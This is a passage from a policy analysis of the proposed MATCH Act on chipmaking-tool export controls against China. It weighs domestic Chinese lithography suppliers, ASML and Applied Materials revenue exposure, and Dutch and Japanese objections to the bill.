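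Beijing has already forced much of this. Since the end of 2025, fabs that add capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese firms, according to Tom's Hardware, and SMIC was testing a domestic immersion machine months before the MATCH Act was introduced. Aishengna would have some customers without a ban, though a ban would give it more. Because the government can tell fabs what to buy, continued equipment sales probably slow Chinese toolmakers much less than Khan and Flynn thought continued chip sales would slow Chinese chipmakers.

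The Act would also make Aishengna's machines harder to build. If the company's Japanese suppliers needed licences that officials would deny by default, Aishengna could struggle to make 20 machines in 2027. Restricting parts is the best answer to ASML's objection, provided that Japan cooperates and Chinese firms cannot soon make the parts themselves. Controls on complete machines alone would send customers to Aishengna without limiting its supply of parts.

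Even poor machines could help China once they worked. If Aishengna's 20 machines were accurate enough, each handled 100 wafers an hour and ran half the time, they could serve about 18,000 wafers a month at 40 exposures a wafer. That is close to all the 7 nm-class wafers that China makes now. The allied deadline would also give Chinese fabs time to stockpile better machines. They have added nearly 60 DUV machines a year since 2023. At that pace they would buy almost 40 more in 240 days, which is more than Aishengna plans to make by the end of 2027. Both House texts require officials who extend the deadline to explain how they have prevented stockpiling, but neither text freezes sales in the meantime.

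### What the toolmakers have lost so far

Khan and Flynn predicted that a tool ban would cost toolmakers sales at first but little in the long run, because chipmakers elsewhere would build the capacity that China lost. The controls so far have not tested this, since foreign toolmakers sold more to China after 2022. ASML's recent results and forecast come closer to a test. Its revenue was about €33 billion in 2025, 29% of it from China, and it expects €43–45 billion in 2026, about 20% of it from China. Its Chinese revenue would therefore fall from about €9.5 billion to about €9 billion, while its revenue elsewhere would rise from about €23 billion to about €35 billion. Even without any sales in China, ASML's revenue would be higher in 2026 than in 2025.

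This supports the forecast, although the AI chip boom caused most of the growth and would have happened without any controls. It also weakens the claim that ASML needs Chinese sales to sustain its research. The claim is stronger for Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, which depend more on China, but Applied Materials expects restrictions to cost it $600–710 million of Chinese revenue this fiscal year, less than 3% of its 2025 sales. Toolmakers' sales rise and fall with chip investment, though, and a company that could absorb the loss of its Chinese customers in 2026 might have to cut research without them in a slump.

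The forecast already looks too optimistic in one respect. Chinese fabs have kept growing instead of losing business to fabs abroad, and they have moved part of their spending from foreign toolmakers to Naura and its domestic rivals. Foreign toolmakers may never recover those sales, even if every government lifted its controls. Naura's revenue in the first three quarters of 2025 was four and a half times its revenue for all of 2020. That money now pays for research at Naura, which has begun to develop its own lithography machines.

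### Forcing the allies to agree

The Act depends on Dutch and Japanese cooperation or on Washington's ability to do without it. The United States has a strong legal claim to control ASML's machines, which contain American technology, and the House text would remove the usual minimum share of American content needed for US controls to apply. But this could seriously strain relations with allies. Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, called the bill "extremely unwise", and on 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the dispute, but the Dutch government also told Politico that the bill's control over ASML was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026),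 *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf, which make key parts for ASML, would also lose business, according to VietnamPlus' *Châu Âu lo ngại tác động từ dự luật của Mỹ*.

In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop American companies' European subsidiaries from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the companies to carry on, and Washington gave up within months. ChinaTalk thinks the MATCH Act is different, because Washington has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese for years and the ban threatens a few companies' profits rather than a country's energy supply. The precedent is still worrying for the Act's supporters, because the US could order ASML to leave China while the Dutch government orders it to stay.

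Whether Congress should write tool controls into law depends partly on how one views the president's bargaining. Many of the controls now rest on regulations that he can suspend, as he suspended the subsidiaries rule in a deal for minerals and soybeans. ChinaTalk argues that a law would keep tools out of such deals and let American negotiators blame Congress. The newsletter amuse on X disagrees. It imagines the Dutch offering to stop servicing the most dangerous Chinese fabs at once if they could keep selling to some older ones, and says the Act might forbid Trump to accept. That would be a loss, because quickly ending servicing at SMIC's advanced fabs could limit China's AI chips more than a slow ban on new machines.

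The law would also last for less time than ChinaTalk suggests. Under both House texts it would expire after five years. If Trump signed it this month, that would be the end of 2031, about the earliest date Khan gave for a commercial Chinese EUV machine. Until then, its force would depend on an administration that wanted a narrower bill. The Dutch trade minister has said that if the Act passes, his government will ask the White House not to enforce it, and Jetten plans to raise the Act with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.
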